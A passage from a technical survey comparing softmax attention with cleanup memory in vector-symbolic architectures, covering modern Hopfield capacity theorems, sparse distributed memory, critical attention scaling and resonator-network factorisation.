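and Kp is the Hopfield update of the query. Softmax attention in this case is a Hopfield cleanup of the query followed by ordinary tensor-product unbinding.

A VSA works in the opposite order. It would take the linear output (0.7, 0.3) and compare it with the fillers in its codebook. The scores are 0.7, 0.3 and −0.7, and a softmax with the same β returns (0.98, 0.02). Both procedures give a result near v₁, so they would be hard to tell apart in an experiment with clean values.

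The difference appears when the value itself is noisy. Suppose the head has stored (0.8, −0.3) instead of v₁, while the codebook still lists (1, 0).

| First stored value | Linear attention | Softmax attention | Linear attention, then codebook cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, (1, 0) | (0.70, 0.30) | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.98, 0.02) |
| Noisy, (0.8, −0.3) | (0.52, 0.03) | (0.80, −0.30) | (0.99, 0.01) |

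Softmax attention finds the right slot but returns the stored value with its noise. The codebook removes the noise, but its correct result here depended on the noise's sign. If the stored value had been (0.8, 0.3), the noise would have added to the leakage from v₂, giving a linear output of (0.52, 0.57), and the codebook would have picked v₂. A system that sharpened the query first and then cleaned the result would get both cases right.

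### Address cleanup and filler cleanup

The softmax in an attention head replaces a noisy query with the stored key it most resembles, before the head reads any values. We can call this address cleanup. A VSA's cleanup memory does filler cleanup, which replaces the retrieved vector with the stored filler it most resembles. The head's multiplication by keys and values does the unbinding and would do it without the softmax, so Dhayalkar is right that a head as a whole unbinds.

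There is a decent argument on Dhayalkar's side, from a result that Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, use for another purpose. The exponential of a dot product is itself a dot product, φ(k)·φ(q), between much longer vectors. The function φ lists the number 1, the entries of the vector, all products of two entries, all products of three, and so on, with suitable scaling. Apart from the division that makes the weights add up to one, softmax attention is therefore

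(Σᵢ vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ)φ(q)

This is again tensor-product unbinding, now with infinitely long role vectors that overlap much less than the original keys. (In their experiments, limited numerical precision cut the series off at about the seventh or eighth order.) On this view, the exponential is part of the unbinding, but it only makes the roles easier to tell apart. No step compares the retrieved filler with a clean one, so the noisy value in the example would still come out noisy.

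The two kinds of cleanup can also give different answers from the same stored pairs. Suppose the first of three slots holds filler A, the other two hold filler B, and the slots' scores are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.35. Filler cleanup starts from 0.40 A + 0.70 B and picks B. Address cleanup with a high β, such as 100, puts 99% of the weight on the first slot and returns A.

An attention head acts as a cleanup memory when its keys and values are the same vectors, which makes it autoassociative. A fixed linear map from each key to its value would work nearly as well, since the output would be the clean vector in a different encoding. In either case the query would have to be the noisy filler, so an earlier part of the network would need to do the unbinding.

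Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, give a reason to expect keys and values to differ: a good key makes a memory easy to tell from others, while a good value preserves its content. In a small simulation, they gave each memory a two-dimensional key and value, assigned it to one of two or three classes, and trained the vectors so that each key would retrieve its class's feature vector. After training, the softmax could easily separate the keys, and the values held the content. They also suggest that the hippocampus has to "clean up" retrieved keys, because noisy input may activate the wrong ones. Here "cleanup" applies to the address, so the term alone doesn't identify which vector is cleaned.

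The Hrrformer, a transformer variant that Alam, Raff and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations*, applies a softmax to the filler. It binds each key to its value by circular convolution and adds all the pairs into one trace. The network uses a query to unbind a noisy value from the trace. It then computes the cosine between that noisy value and each original value in the sequence, applies a softmax to the cosines, and weights the original values by the results. Alam and colleagues call this a cleanup step and report that the network performs no better than random guessing without it.

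This cleanup is weak, however. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so without an extra β the best match gets at most e², or about 7.4, times the weight of the worst. In a sequence of thousands of tokens, that ratio is far too small to select a single one. The Hrrformer paper explains the denoising by saying that noise affects all the scores similarly and that a softmax ignores any constant added to every score. This is true of a shared offset but not of noise that differs between scores. The paper also acknowledges that the Hrrformer differs from standard attention, so the model shows what filler cleanup would look like but not that ordinary heads do it.

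Dhayalkar reports no experiments and calls the account a "conceptual synthesis". He expects attention to resemble VSA unbinding best when keys are nearly perpendicular, attention weights are sparse, and normalisation keeps the geometry consistent. He proposes three measurements: whether a probe can recover a filler when given its role, how quickly recovery deteriorates as more bound pairs are added, and how well a known binding operation such as convolution fits what a head does. These could show that a head unbinds, but detecting filler cleanup would require corrupting a value and checking whether the output is cleaner than the corrupted value, as in the second row of the table.

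### Separate slots and the noise that remains

A VSA trace adds all its pairs together, while softmax attention keeps each key-value pair in its own slot of the cache, as *Neural Computation Without Slots* (Bhandarkar and McClelland, 2025) emphasises. If the softmax puts nearly all the weight on one slot, that slot's value comes out almost free of crosstalk, however many other pairs the cache holds. In the eight-pair trace from the first section, by contrast, the other seven pairs added noise even though the role was known exactly.

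Keeping the pairs in separate slots helps only if a nonlinearity is applied to the scores before the values are added up. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, point out that without a softmax, a cache that grows forever can do no more than a matrix of fixed size. The regrouping above shows why, since V(Kᵀq) and (VKᵀ)q are the same vector.

Zhong and colleagues estimate how much difference the exponential makes. For N pairs of random vectors and a query that exactly equals one of the keys, the ratio of squared noise to squared signal is about

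N / dₖ for linear attention, and

N / exp(2(τ − 1)dₖ/τ²) for softmax attention,

where τ is the number that divides the scores, normally √dₖ. With 1,000 pairs and keys of 64 entries, the linear ratio is about 16 and the softmax ratio is below 0.001. Trained keys are not random and real queries are not exact copies of keys, so these numbers are best read as an idealised comparison.

Trained models differ in the same direction. Sieberling and colleagues compared a standard transformer with Gated DeltaNet, each with about 380 million parameters. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention that fades old pairs and erases what a key previously retrieved before writing a new value. The two models did about equally well on general zero-shot tests (52.6 and 53.1), but on tasks that require recalling something from the text, the transformer scored 41.6 and Gated DeltaNet 26.2. Binding each value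 to a second key as well, which made the memory four times larger, raised Gated DeltaNet's recall score to 31.1. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax, because the transformer's cache grows by 12.6 megabytes per thousand tokens, while Gated DeltaNet's memory is fixed at 6.3 megabytes.

Systems that unbind first are subject to crosstalk. *Holographic Memory for Zero-Shot Compositional Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes one that applies a softmax Hopfield cleanup after unbinding. Its main bottleneck was noise from superposition, which was measurable after a single unbinding, before the cleanup.

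In attention, the noise comes instead from the superposed residual stream vectors behind the queries, keys and values. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) analyses how this noise affects the match between queries and keys. It examines how many relations between items ("this one should attend to that one") a layer can get right when the embeddings have far fewer dimensions than there are items. Features that share dimensions interfere in the scores, and the interference grows with the number of relations a single head handles. Splitting the same total key size among more heads therefore helps, even when each item has only one correct target. The advantage persisted in a small transformer block trained on frozen GPT-2 embeddings.

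Adler also argues that the value path can amplify what the match has selected but can't reliably repair a systematically wrong match. Noise in a value is a separate problem, which the softmax can't remove. The value matrix can remove noise confined to the directions it discards, but it can't choose between candidate fillers because it applies the same linear map to every vector.

### Attention as sparse distributed memory

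In *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) arrive at the softmax without an energy function. Sparse distributed memory, which Kanerva introduced in 1988, stores n-bit strings in many artificial neurons, each with a fixed random n-bit address. Every pattern has an address and a "pointer", the content to be returned. The pointer may be the pattern's own address, which makes the memory autoassociative, or the address of another pattern. For example, in a memory of the alphabet, A could point to B and B to C.

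The memory writes a pattern by adding the pattern's pointer to every neuron whose address is within d bits of the pattern's address. It reads by averaging the pointers in all the neurons within d bits of the query and setting each bit of the result to the majority value. Each neuron holds a superposition of many pointers, but a pattern whose address is close to the query was written to more of the neurons being read. The weight of its pointer in the average is the number of neurons within d bits of both the query and the pattern's address.

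The following counts show how this weight behaves in a small case with 10-bit addresses, d = 3, and one neuron at each of the 1,024 possible addresses.

| Bits in which query and pattern address differ | Neurons within 3 bits of both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 176 |
| 2 | 92 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 6 | 20 |
| 8 | 0 |

Each step roughly halves the count until it reaches zero, so the weight falls approximately exponentially with distance. Bricken and Pehlevan write it as c₁ exp(−c₂ × distance). They then map the bit strings to continuous vectors of length one, where the distance corresponds to n(1 − cosine)/2. The weight becomes proportional to exp(β × cosine), and dividing by the sum of all the weights gives the softmax.

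The derivation needs queries and keys of length one and a β fitted to the chosen d. It also assumes that the neurons cover the address space evenly. Ordinary attention doesn't scale its queries and keys to length one, although layer normalisation has a similar effect, and the exponential fits best for the nearest patterns, which carry most of the weight. (They also looked for suitable values of β in trained models, including GPT-2.)

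In this derivation too, the softmax weights depend only on addresses, which supports the address reading. The majority vote at the end is a crude filler cleanup. It acts on the content, forcing every bit to 0 or 1 and so removing small contributions from other patterns. Bricken and Pehlevan relate this vote to the linear projection and normalisation that follow attention in a transformer, but this is the loosest part of the analogy, because neither operation forces a vector onto one of a fixed set of values.

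### Which items a head can return

Even if a head had matching keys and values, it could clean up a noisy vector only to the items on its list, which in self-attention is the context. Suppose the input is "The capital of France is" and the earlier layers have built a noisy vector for "Paris" at the last position. The word "Paris" hasn't appeared, so there is no key for it unless an earlier layer has written something like it at one of the five positions. The softmax weights must add up to one, so the head still returns a blend of the values at those positions. A softmax alone also can't signal that nothing matched, which Plate wanted a cleanup memory to do.

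Cleanup over a whole vocabulary would have to happen in a part of the model whose list doesn't depend on the text. The feed-forward layers are one candidate. Zhong and colleagues write such a layer as

Σᵢ vᵢ ReLU(kᵢ·x)

where kᵢ and vᵢ are rows of its two weight matrices and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It has the form of attention over keys and values that the model fixed during training. They suggest that attention holds facts such as the name of a new person in the text, and the feed-forward layers hold facts such as the name of a celebrity. Bricken and Pehlevan cite an experiment in which other researchers replaced the feed-forward layers with extra learned keys and values inside attention and got equally good performance.

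A feed-forward layer can therefore cover the whole vocabulary, but its cleanup is not sharp enough. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the ReLU only halves the noise ratio of linear attention, to about 8 for 1,000 random pairs of 64-entry vectors. Their formula omits biases, which could act as thresholds, and several successive layers might do better than one. The layer's keys and values are also separate parameters, so training would have to make them match.

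The final choice of a token fits cleanup more closely. The model takes the dot product of the last position's vector with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary, applies a softmax, and picks one token. At the next step, the input at the new position is that token's own vector, without the earlier noise. Apart from the random sampling that many systems use, this is the argmax over a codebook from the first section. It is also autoassociative in models that use the same table of vectors for input and output, as the original transformer did.

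But it happens only after the last layer and applies only to single tokens. An intermediate result passed between layers isn't treated this way unless the model writes it out as text.

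## What the capacity theorems guarantee

A cleanup memory has to tell apart all the entries in its codebook, which may number in the tens of thousands, so the main attraction of modern Hopfield networks is their capacity. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that their network can store a number of random patterns that grows exponentially with the dimension. How much this helps with cleanup depends on β and on how noisy the query is.

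### Storing and retrieving

Ramsauer and colleagues draw a sphere around each pattern so that no two spheres overlap. The network stores a pattern if the pattern's sphere contains a single fixed point and every starting state inside the sphere converges to that point. The network retrieves the pattern if the updates bring the state within a chosen tolerance ε of the fixed point. The retrieval error is the distance from the resulting state to the pattern itself.

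This standard is looser than that of a codebook lookup, which returns an exact copy. A softmax gives every pattern some weight, so the fixed point is only near the stored pattern. The definition also sets no minimum size for the spheres. The proof uses spheres of radius 1/(βNM), where N is the number of patterns and M is the length of the longest one. The region of guaranteed convergence therefore shrinks as more patterns are stored.

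### Growth rates

| Network | Number of random patterns | At d = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (square) | about 0.138d | 18 |
| Polynomial (xⁿ) | proportional to d^(n−1) | on the order of 16,000 for n = 3 |
| Exponential, two-valued neurons | 2^(d/2) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Exponential, continuous | at least √p · c^((d−1)/4) | depends on β and pattern length |

These rates don't all use the same standard for retrieval. The classical limit of 0.138d allows a small fraction of wrong entries in the retrieved pattern. If every pattern must be retrieved without errors, the limit is below d/(4 ln d), which is fewer than seven patterns at d = 128.

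The polynomial rate follows from the comparison of pulls on a single neuron in the section on energies. The right pattern pulls with a strength proportional to d^(n−1). The wrong patterns have dot products of around √d with the state, so N of them have a combined pull proportional to √N · d^((n−1)/2). The two are equal when N is proportional to d^(n−1). (*Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) gives the looser rate O(dⁿ).)

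How much error the two-valued exponential network can correct depends on how many patterns it stores. At 2^(d/2) patterns, every pattern is still a fixed point, but the network can't repair errors. Demircigil and colleagues proved that with fewer patterns, a number that can still be exponential in d, it repairs a fixed fraction of flipped entries. Ramsauer and colleagues say that the network's radius of attraction vanishes, while the tutorial *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) says that it keeps large basins of attraction. Both can be right, because they appear to refer to different numbers of patterns.

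### Numbers in the continuous bound

Theorem 3 of Ramsauer and colleagues concerns random patterns on a sphere of radius M = K√(d − 1), so K is roughly the typical size of one entry. With probability 1 − p, the network can store at least

N = √p · c^((d−1)/4)

patterns, where

a = (2/(d − 1)) · (1 + ln(2βK²p(d − 1)))

b = 2K²β/5

c = b / W₀(exp(a + ln b))

W₀ is the Lambert function, where W₀(x) is the number w that satisfies w·eʷ = x. A side condition on c is equivalent to requiring that the bound be at least two patterns.

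The paper works out c for two settings. In the first, where d = 20, K = 3, β = 1 and p = 0.001, a is −0.008 and b is 3.6, so the Lambert function returns 1.141 and c is 3.15. Raising c to the power 19/4 gives 234, and multiplying by √0.001 gives 7.4. The table shows the results for both of the paper's settings and for two settings at d = 128, all with p = 0.001.

| d | K | β | c | Patterns guaranteed |
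|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 3.15 | 7 |
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 11 |
| 128 | 3 | 1 | 3.10 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 128 | 3 | 1/√128 | 1.29 | 107 |

In both of the paper's own settings, the guaranteed number of patterns is smaller than the number of dimensions. The third row shows that exponential growth takes over at a moderate size. But at that load the spheres in the proof have a radius of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, while the patterns have a length of 34, so the guarantee covers only queries practically identical to a stored pattern.

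### Why the transformer's β breaks exponential growth

The last two rows differ only in β. Setting β to 1/√d, as transformers do, reduces the guaranteed capacity from 10¹⁴ patterns to about a hundred.

When b is small, c is close to 1 + b, so c^((d−1)/4) is roughly exp(b(d − 1)/4), which equals exp(K²β(d − 1)/10). The exponent grows in proportion to d if β is constant, but only as K²√d/10 if β = 1/√d. To restore exponential growth in d, K² would have to grow as √d, and the length of the patterns, K√(d − 1), would then grow as d^(3/4) instead of the usual √d. A trained model could achieve this by learning longer queries and keys, but the architecture doesn't require it.

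For vectors whose entries have variance one, K is about 1. The bound is then useless at the transformer's scaling, because it is only 0.4 patterns at d = 128 and less than two at d = 1,024.

By a direct estimate, the network does much better than this. Suppose the query equals one of the stored keys, with d = 128 and K = 1. After scaling, the right key scores 128/√128, or 11.3, so it contributes e^11.3, about 82,000, to the softmax sum. The wrong keys' scores are roughly normal with variance one, and each contributes 1.65 on average. The right key therefore keeps more than half the weight until there are about 50,000 keys. At d = 1,024, the limit is about 5 × 10¹³ keys. Both limits are more than enough for a codebook, but capacity still grows exponentially in √d, not in d.

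### Exact thresholds from statistical physics

Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, write the number of patterns N as e^(αd) and calculate the largest α at which retrieval still works as d goes to infinity. *Geometric Entropy and Retrieval Phase Transitions in Continuous Thermal Dense Associative Memory* (2026) points out that this α is ln(N)/d, whereas the classical 0.138 is a value of N/d.

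The method splits the sum of exponentials in the energy into a signal, the term for the right pattern, and noise, the sum of all the other terms. Both are exponential in d, so the one with the larger exponent dominates. The noise has the same form as the random energy model, a solved model in the physics of disordered materials, so its exponent can be taken from that model. If the signal is larger, the energy near the pattern is a quadratic bowl and one update reaches the bottom, but if the noise is larger, the bowl disappears.

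For patterns on a sphere with K = 1 and a small β, the threshold α is close to β, while the bound of Ramsauer and colleagues gives β/10. This difference is in the exponent, so it has a large effect on the number of patterns. For the last row of the table above, the formula of Lucibello and Mézard puts the threshold at about 10³⁰ patterns, compared with a guarantee of 107. A usable memory would have to hold fewer patterns than the threshold, because the basins of attraction vanish there. Lucibello and Mézard also treat a β that falls as 1/√d and confirm that the capacity then grows only exponentially in √d.

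As β grows, the threshold for patterns on a sphere rises without limit. But the symbol vectors in Plate's scheme are Gaussian, so their lengths vary, and a long pattern can score higher than a shorter one even when the query is the shorter one. For a typical Gaussian pattern, the threshold stops rising at α = 1/2. For all patterns at once, Lucibello and Mézard show only that it reaches at least ln(2)/4, or about 0.17. With 1,024 dimensions, even this lower bound allows e^177 patterns, so it doesn't restrict any real codebook.

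Parts of their derivation are not rigorous, as they acknowledge. They could simulate only small networks because the number of patterns grows so fast, but extrapolations from those simulations agree reasonably well with the theory.

### How much noise the theorems tolerate

So far the query has been equal or very close to a stored pattern. A cleanup memory gets queries that are much further away. Theorem 5 of Ramsauer and colleagues bounds the error after one update by

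2(N − 1) · M · exp(−β(Δ − 2rM))

where r is the distance from the query to the right pattern (or from the fixed point to the pattern, if that is larger). Δ is the pattern's separation, its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. The error is exponentially small in Δ, but only while r is less than Δ/(2M). Beyond that the exponent is positive, and the bound is larger than any error the network could make.

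For nearly perpendicular patterns of equal length, Δ is close to M², so the query must lie within half a pattern length of its target. In the first section's codebook of 10,000 symbols in 1,024 dimensions, the symbol most similar to the target has a cosine of about 0.12 with it, which lowers the limit to 0.44 pattern lengths.

Unbinding noise far exceeds this limit. In the example with eight pairs, the noise had a squared length of 8, so the query is 2.8 pattern lengths from the right filler. Even a trace with a single pair produces an error of about one pattern length. Shrinking the query doesn't help, because any vector within half a pattern length of a pattern is less than 30 degrees from it, and the unbound vector was about 70 degrees from the right filler.

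Yet the lookup in that example practically never failed. The theorem has to hold for the worst possible noise, which points straight at a wrong pattern, so the proof assumes that the dot product between the noise and a wrong pattern takes its largest possible value, rM. For random noise this dot product is much smaller, typically 0.09 in the example instead of 2.8.

Lucibello and Mézard analyse this case too. When the number of patterns is far below the exponential limit, a query in a random direction around the right pattern succeeds in one update if its cosine with that pattern is above

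√(2 ln N / d)

For 10,000 patterns in 1,024 dimensions, the minimum cosine is 0.13, an angle of 82 degrees. The unbound vector had a cosine of 0.33, well above this minimum.

The softmax also has to be sharp enough. For codebook vectors of length one, the correct filler in the example gets half the weight at a β of about 10 and 99% at about 15. The transformer's scaling, applied to vectors whose entries have variance one, is equivalent to a β of 32 here, which is more than enough. But if a normalisation step first shrinks the unbound vector to the length of a codebook vector, the effective β falls to 11 and the correct filler gets about 72% of the weight.

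Real attention heads have much shorter keys. With 64 entries per key, as in the original transformer, the minimum cosine for 10,000 candidates is 0.54, so an unbound vector with a cosine of 0.33 would usually fail even with an argmax. The interference in a trained network's residual stream also may not be random. If two features often occur together, the noise from one could systematically point towards a wrong key, and the worst-case bound would then be more relevant.

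### Pairs in a trace and entries in a codebook

The cosine condition also shows how many pairs a trace can hold. After unbinding a trace of k pairs, the cosine with the right filler is about 1/√(k + 1). Cleanup then works if 1/(k + 1) is greater than 2 ln(N)/d, and we can solve this for either quantity:

k + 1 < d / (2 ln N)

N < exp(d / (2(k + 1)))

The number of pairs a trace can hold grows linearly with the dimension, as in Plate's formula. With 1,024 dimensions and 10,000 symbols, the limit is about 54 pairs, which is consistent with the first section, where occasional errors appeared at 32. The number of codebook entries that cleanup can tell apart grows exponentially with the dimension. It is about 5 × 10²⁴ with eight pairs in the trace and about 10¹³ with 16.

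The exponential capacity of a modern Hopfield network is the second of these limits. It doesn't let a trace hold more pairs, because the pairs interfere when they are added together, before the softmax is applied. A larger codebook even reduces the number of pairs a trace can hold. Going from 10,000 symbols to 100 million halves it.

The exponential number of patterns is not an advantage of the softmax over Plate's lookup table, because the cosine condition comes from the geometry of random vectors. Lucibello and Mézard find that for a fixed number of patterns, the basins of attraction grow with β only up to a point. Their final size depends only on how close the nearest wrong pattern is, which limits the argmax equally.

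Both memories also hold every pattern explicitly. A classical Hopfield network has about d² connection strengths however many patterns they encode, but a modern one keeps the full matrix of patterns. The 10¹⁴ patterns in the table above would take up 33 petabytes at two bytes per entry, and every query would have to be compared with all of them. Lucibello and Mézard describe the exponential number of operations as the price of the exponential capacity. (Codebooks with a special structure, like the one of Liu and colleagues, are faster to search.)

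### Sparse variants and exact retrieval

Softmax leaves small weights on patterns other than the one being retrieved. To avoid this, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model*, replaced it with sparsemax, which finds the non-negative weights that sum to one and lie closest to the scores. Low scores get a weight of exactly zero. For the scores 2, 0.5 and 0.3, softmax returns 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13, while sparsemax returns 1, 0 and 0. They proved that the sparse model has exponential capacity and a tighter error bound than the softmax version.

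Santos, Niculae and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks*, prove a stronger result for a family of such functions. One update returns pattern xᵢ exactly if the query ξ satisfies

ξ·xᵢ − ξ·xⱼ ≥ m/β

for every other pattern xⱼ. The margin m is 1 for sparsemax. It increases without limit as the functions in the family approach softmax, which has no finite margin. They note that the bound of Hu and colleagues contains an extra term involving the pattern length and so can't establish exact retrieval, although sparsemax does achieve it.

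This theorem suits VSAs better than Theorem 5 because its condition concerns dot products rather than distance. In the example with eight pairs, the query's dot product with the right filler was about 0.6 higher than with the best wrong entry, so sparsemax returns an exact copy of the filler for any β above 1.7, even though the query is nearly three vector lengths from the filler.

Santos and colleagues also give a version that holds for noise in any direction, but its noise tolerance is again small. If the patterns are evenly spaced on a sphere, the network can store on the order of (2/√3)^d of them and retrieve them exactly, but the query has to lie within a quarter of a pattern length of its target, minus a term that shrinks as β grows. According to *Geometric Entropy and Retrieval Phase Transitions in Continuous Thermal Dense Associative Memory*, the log-sum-ReLU energy function also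 combines exact retrieval with exponential capacity, without using exponentials.

Sparse weights can't correct a query that scores highest against the wrong entry, so they can return an exact copy of the wrong pattern. They mainly help when later steps need a vector free of small residues, as in Plate's nested structures. The guarantees of exact retrieval don't apply to standard transformers, which use softmax.

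### How β must grow with the context

In self-attention, the number of stored patterns is the number of tokens in the context, which can range from ten to a million, while β normally stays at 1/√dₖ. If the right key's score exceeds that of each of N other keys by g, the right key gets e^(βg) times the attention weight of any one of them. Its share of the total weight therefore falls below half once N exceeds e^(βg). For the right key to keep at least half the weight as N grows, β has to grow as ln(N)/g.

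Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove a precise version in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, for a simple model in which all pairs of tokens have the same cosine similarity ρ and the learned matrices leave vectors unchanged. For N tokens, the critical value is β = ln(N)/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, it is 13.8 for a thousand tokens and 27.6 for a million. When β is well below the critical value, each token's output is close to the average of all the tokens, and when β is well above it, each token attends only to itself and the layer returns its input.

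Chen and colleagues count both outcomes as failures, the second because tokens no longer exchange information. For a cleanup memory, however, the second outcome is correct, because the memory should return the stored pattern that the query matches. A head that cleans up should therefore operate above the critical β, while a head that combines information from several tokens should operate near it.

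The critical β grows at different rates under other models of the scores. If the scores are independent Gaussians, it grows as √(ln N). *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places random keys on a sphere in d dimensions and fixes a query that has no intended match. The nearest key is only slightly closer than the next one, and the difference shrinks as keys are added. The critical β grows as N^(2/(d−1)), which is proportional to N in three dimensions. In 128 dimensions, a context a thousand times longer raises it by only 11%. Above the critical β, attention selects the nearest key, even if the match is poor. Cleanup is closer to the model of Chen and colleagues, since one stored pattern is supposed to match much better than the rest.

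These laws are special cases of a more general rule. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) derives it for any list of scores. The critical β is the largest value of ln(count)/t over all gaps t, where count is the number of keys whose scores are within t of the highest, including the highest itself. When β is far below this value, the top two keys get almost the same weight, and when it is far above, one key gets nearly all the weight. In the model of Chen and colleagues, all the competitors are at a gap of 1 − ρ, which gives ln(N)/(1 − ρ) again.

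Hayase and Karakida applied the rule to two trained models, writing the critical β as a power of ln N:

| Model | Power estimated from attention scores | Power that worked best or that the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat, 16,384 tokens | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, 32,768 tokens | 1.7 to 1.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT with 124 million parameters, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.35 to 0.46 |

For Qwen, the last column shows the power that gave the lowest perplexity, of the powers tested, on contexts longer than the 8,192 tokens it was trained on. For the small GPT, it comes from a separate β learned for each position. Qwen's built-in scaling and several other long-context methods use a power of 1, which wasn't the best choice in either model. The two columns agree fairly well, which supports using the rule to set β. But the rule concerns only how sharply attention separates the highest-scoring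 key from the rest, and that key may not be the right one.

### Correlated distractors

Most of these theorems assume that the random patterns are independent, but real codebooks and contexts contain groups of similar items. For example, Plate's vectors for people share a component, and a word may occur many times in a text. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (Park, 2026) analyzes how such groups affect retrieval. In its model, one relevant key competes with exponentially many distractors that come in clusters, and scores within a cluster have correlation ρ. The signal s is the relevant key's score divided by d, roughly its cosine with the query.

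With independent distractors and a large enough β, the relevant key outweighs the distractors if s is above √(2 ln N / d), which is also Lucibello and Mézard's condition. Similarity among distractors is not harmful in itself. Making a fixed number of them more similar to one another lowers the expected logarithm of their combined weight, because their scores vary together and there are fewer independent chances of a high one. Adding copies of existing distractors raises it, because each copy adds a term to the softmax sum.

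One can correct for copies by dividing each distractor's weight by the size of its cluster. Park proves that with C clusters, s must still be above √(2 ln C / d), even if one chooses β after seeing all the scores, because the highest score in a large cluster can be high by chance. Averaging the scores in each cluster before the softmax removes this variation and multiplies the threshold by √ρ. With 10,000 clusters in 128 dimensions and ρ = 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.38 to 0.34.

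Both remedies require knowing which items belong together, and an ordinary attention head doesn't have that information. The thresholds also assume a β that doesn't shrink with d, which makes it √d times larger than under the transformer's scaling. In a test with sentence embeddings from a fixed encoder, averaging helped when the relevant item stood alone, but it could discard useful evidence when several items in the same group were relevant.

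## Simulations of softmax cleanup in vector-symbolic systems

The capacity thresholds assume that β is large enough, but anyone building a VSA has to choose a specific value. The worked example with 1,024 dimensions, 10,000 symbols and eight bound pairs shows how much this choice matters.

### Choosing β for cleanup

After unbinding, the right filler scores about 1, while the wrong symbols score around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.094. In the softmax, the right filler contributes e^β to the sum. Each wrong symbol contributes e^(0.0044β²) on average, where 0.0044 is half the variance of its score. The right filler's weight is therefore about

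e^β / (e^β + 10,000 · e^(0.0044β²))

for any β up to about 40. (Beyond that, the formula overstates what the wrong symbols contribute.)

| β | Weight on the right filler | Cosine between the output and the right filler |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1/√1,024 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.59 | above 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | above 0.999 |

At β = 0, every symbol gets the same weight, so the output is the mean of the codebook whatever the query. A β of 1/√1,024 gives nearly the same result. This is worse than no cleanup, since the unbound vector already had a cosine of 0.33 with the right filler. The same formula works in transformers only because their vectors have much larger norms.

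At the other extreme, the softmax turns into the argmax, because the ratio between the top two weights grows without limit as β increases.

The cosines rise at a much lower β than the weights. At β = 10, wrong symbols still hold 41% of the weight, but it is spread over thousands of nearly perpendicular vectors, which mostly cancel out. The output is a nearly clean copy of the right filler at 0.59 of its length, and rescaling restores the length. If the leftover weight fell on a few symbols similar to one another, their vectors would not cancel.

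At β = 10, the correct filler's weight also varies widely, from roughly 0.31 to 0.81, because its score varies by about 0.11 from one trace to the next. At β = 20, the weight stays above 0.99. If the noise is Gaussian, Bayes' rule gives 128 as the β that minimizes expected squared error here.

*Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) uses the entropy of the weights to locate the change from averaging to retrieval. The entropy is highest when all the weights are equal and zero when one entry has all the weight. For random patterns and a query of length one, the paper puts the change at a β of about √d, or 32 for 1,024 dimensions. The unbound vector here has length 3, so the equivalent β is about 11, close to the 9.6 at which the right filler reaches half the weight. The agreement is partly luck, because the √d rule does not account for the size of the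 codebook. With only 100 symbols, the right filler would reach half the weight at a β of 4.7.

### Factoring a product of several vectors

The examples so far had a known role and one unknown filler. Some VSAs bind several unknown vectors, called factors, into a single product, such as one vector each for the colour, size and identity of a digit in an image. Binding is often element-wise multiplication of vectors of +1s and −1s, so each vector is its own inverse. Unbinding one factor requires knowing all the others, and with F factors and n candidates for each, there are n^F possible products.

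A resonator network avoids this by estimating all the factors at once. Each estimate starts as the average of that factor's codebook. To update its estimate of x in s = x * y * z, the network multiplies s by its current estimates of y and z, which gives a noisy version of x, and cleans this up against the codebook for x. It does the same for the other factors and repeats the cycle until the estimates stop changing.

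The original cleanup step weights every codebook vector by its raw similarity to the noisy vector, without a softmax, then adds the weighted vectors and takes the sign of each entry. *Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition* (2026) describes the full system as a set of coupled Hopfield networks, one for each factor. The correct factorisation is a fixed point as long as none of these networks is over capacity, although the search may never reach it.

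Yeung, Poduval and Imani (2024), in *Self-Attention Based Semantic Decomposition in Vector Symbolic Architectures*, replaced that step with

x̂_new = X softmax(βXᵀ(s * ô) / D)

where ô is the product of the other guesses and D is the dimension. Dividing by D gives an exact match a score of 1. They set β to 250, which looks extreme next to the 20 that was enough above, but the softmax starts out soft. Suppose there are three factors with 17 candidates each. At the first step, the other two guesses are averages of 17 vectors, so the right entry scores only about 1/17², or 0.0035. Multiplied by 250 this is 0.87, which gives the right entry about 2.4 times the weight of a typical wrong one. As the guesses approach actual codebook vectors, its score rises to 1 and it takes all the weight. The network thus moves from averaging to selecting without any change in β.

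They ran 1,000 trials for each setting with random codebooks. With two factors, the rules were about equally accurate across the search-space sizes tested. With more than two, the softmax rule was more accurate, and its lead grew with the number of factors. They also tested sums of several products, as in a scene with several objects, and counted a run as successful if it found any one of the products. The next table gives the success rates for about 5,000 possible products, with the softmax rule first and the original rule second. The codebook sizes follow from the size of the search space.

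| Factors | Entries per codebook | One product | Sum of three | Sum of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 71 | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.377 / 0.433 | 0.178 / 0.380 |
| 4 | about 8 | 0.977 / 0.438 | 0.708 / 0.272 | 0.291 / 0.106 |
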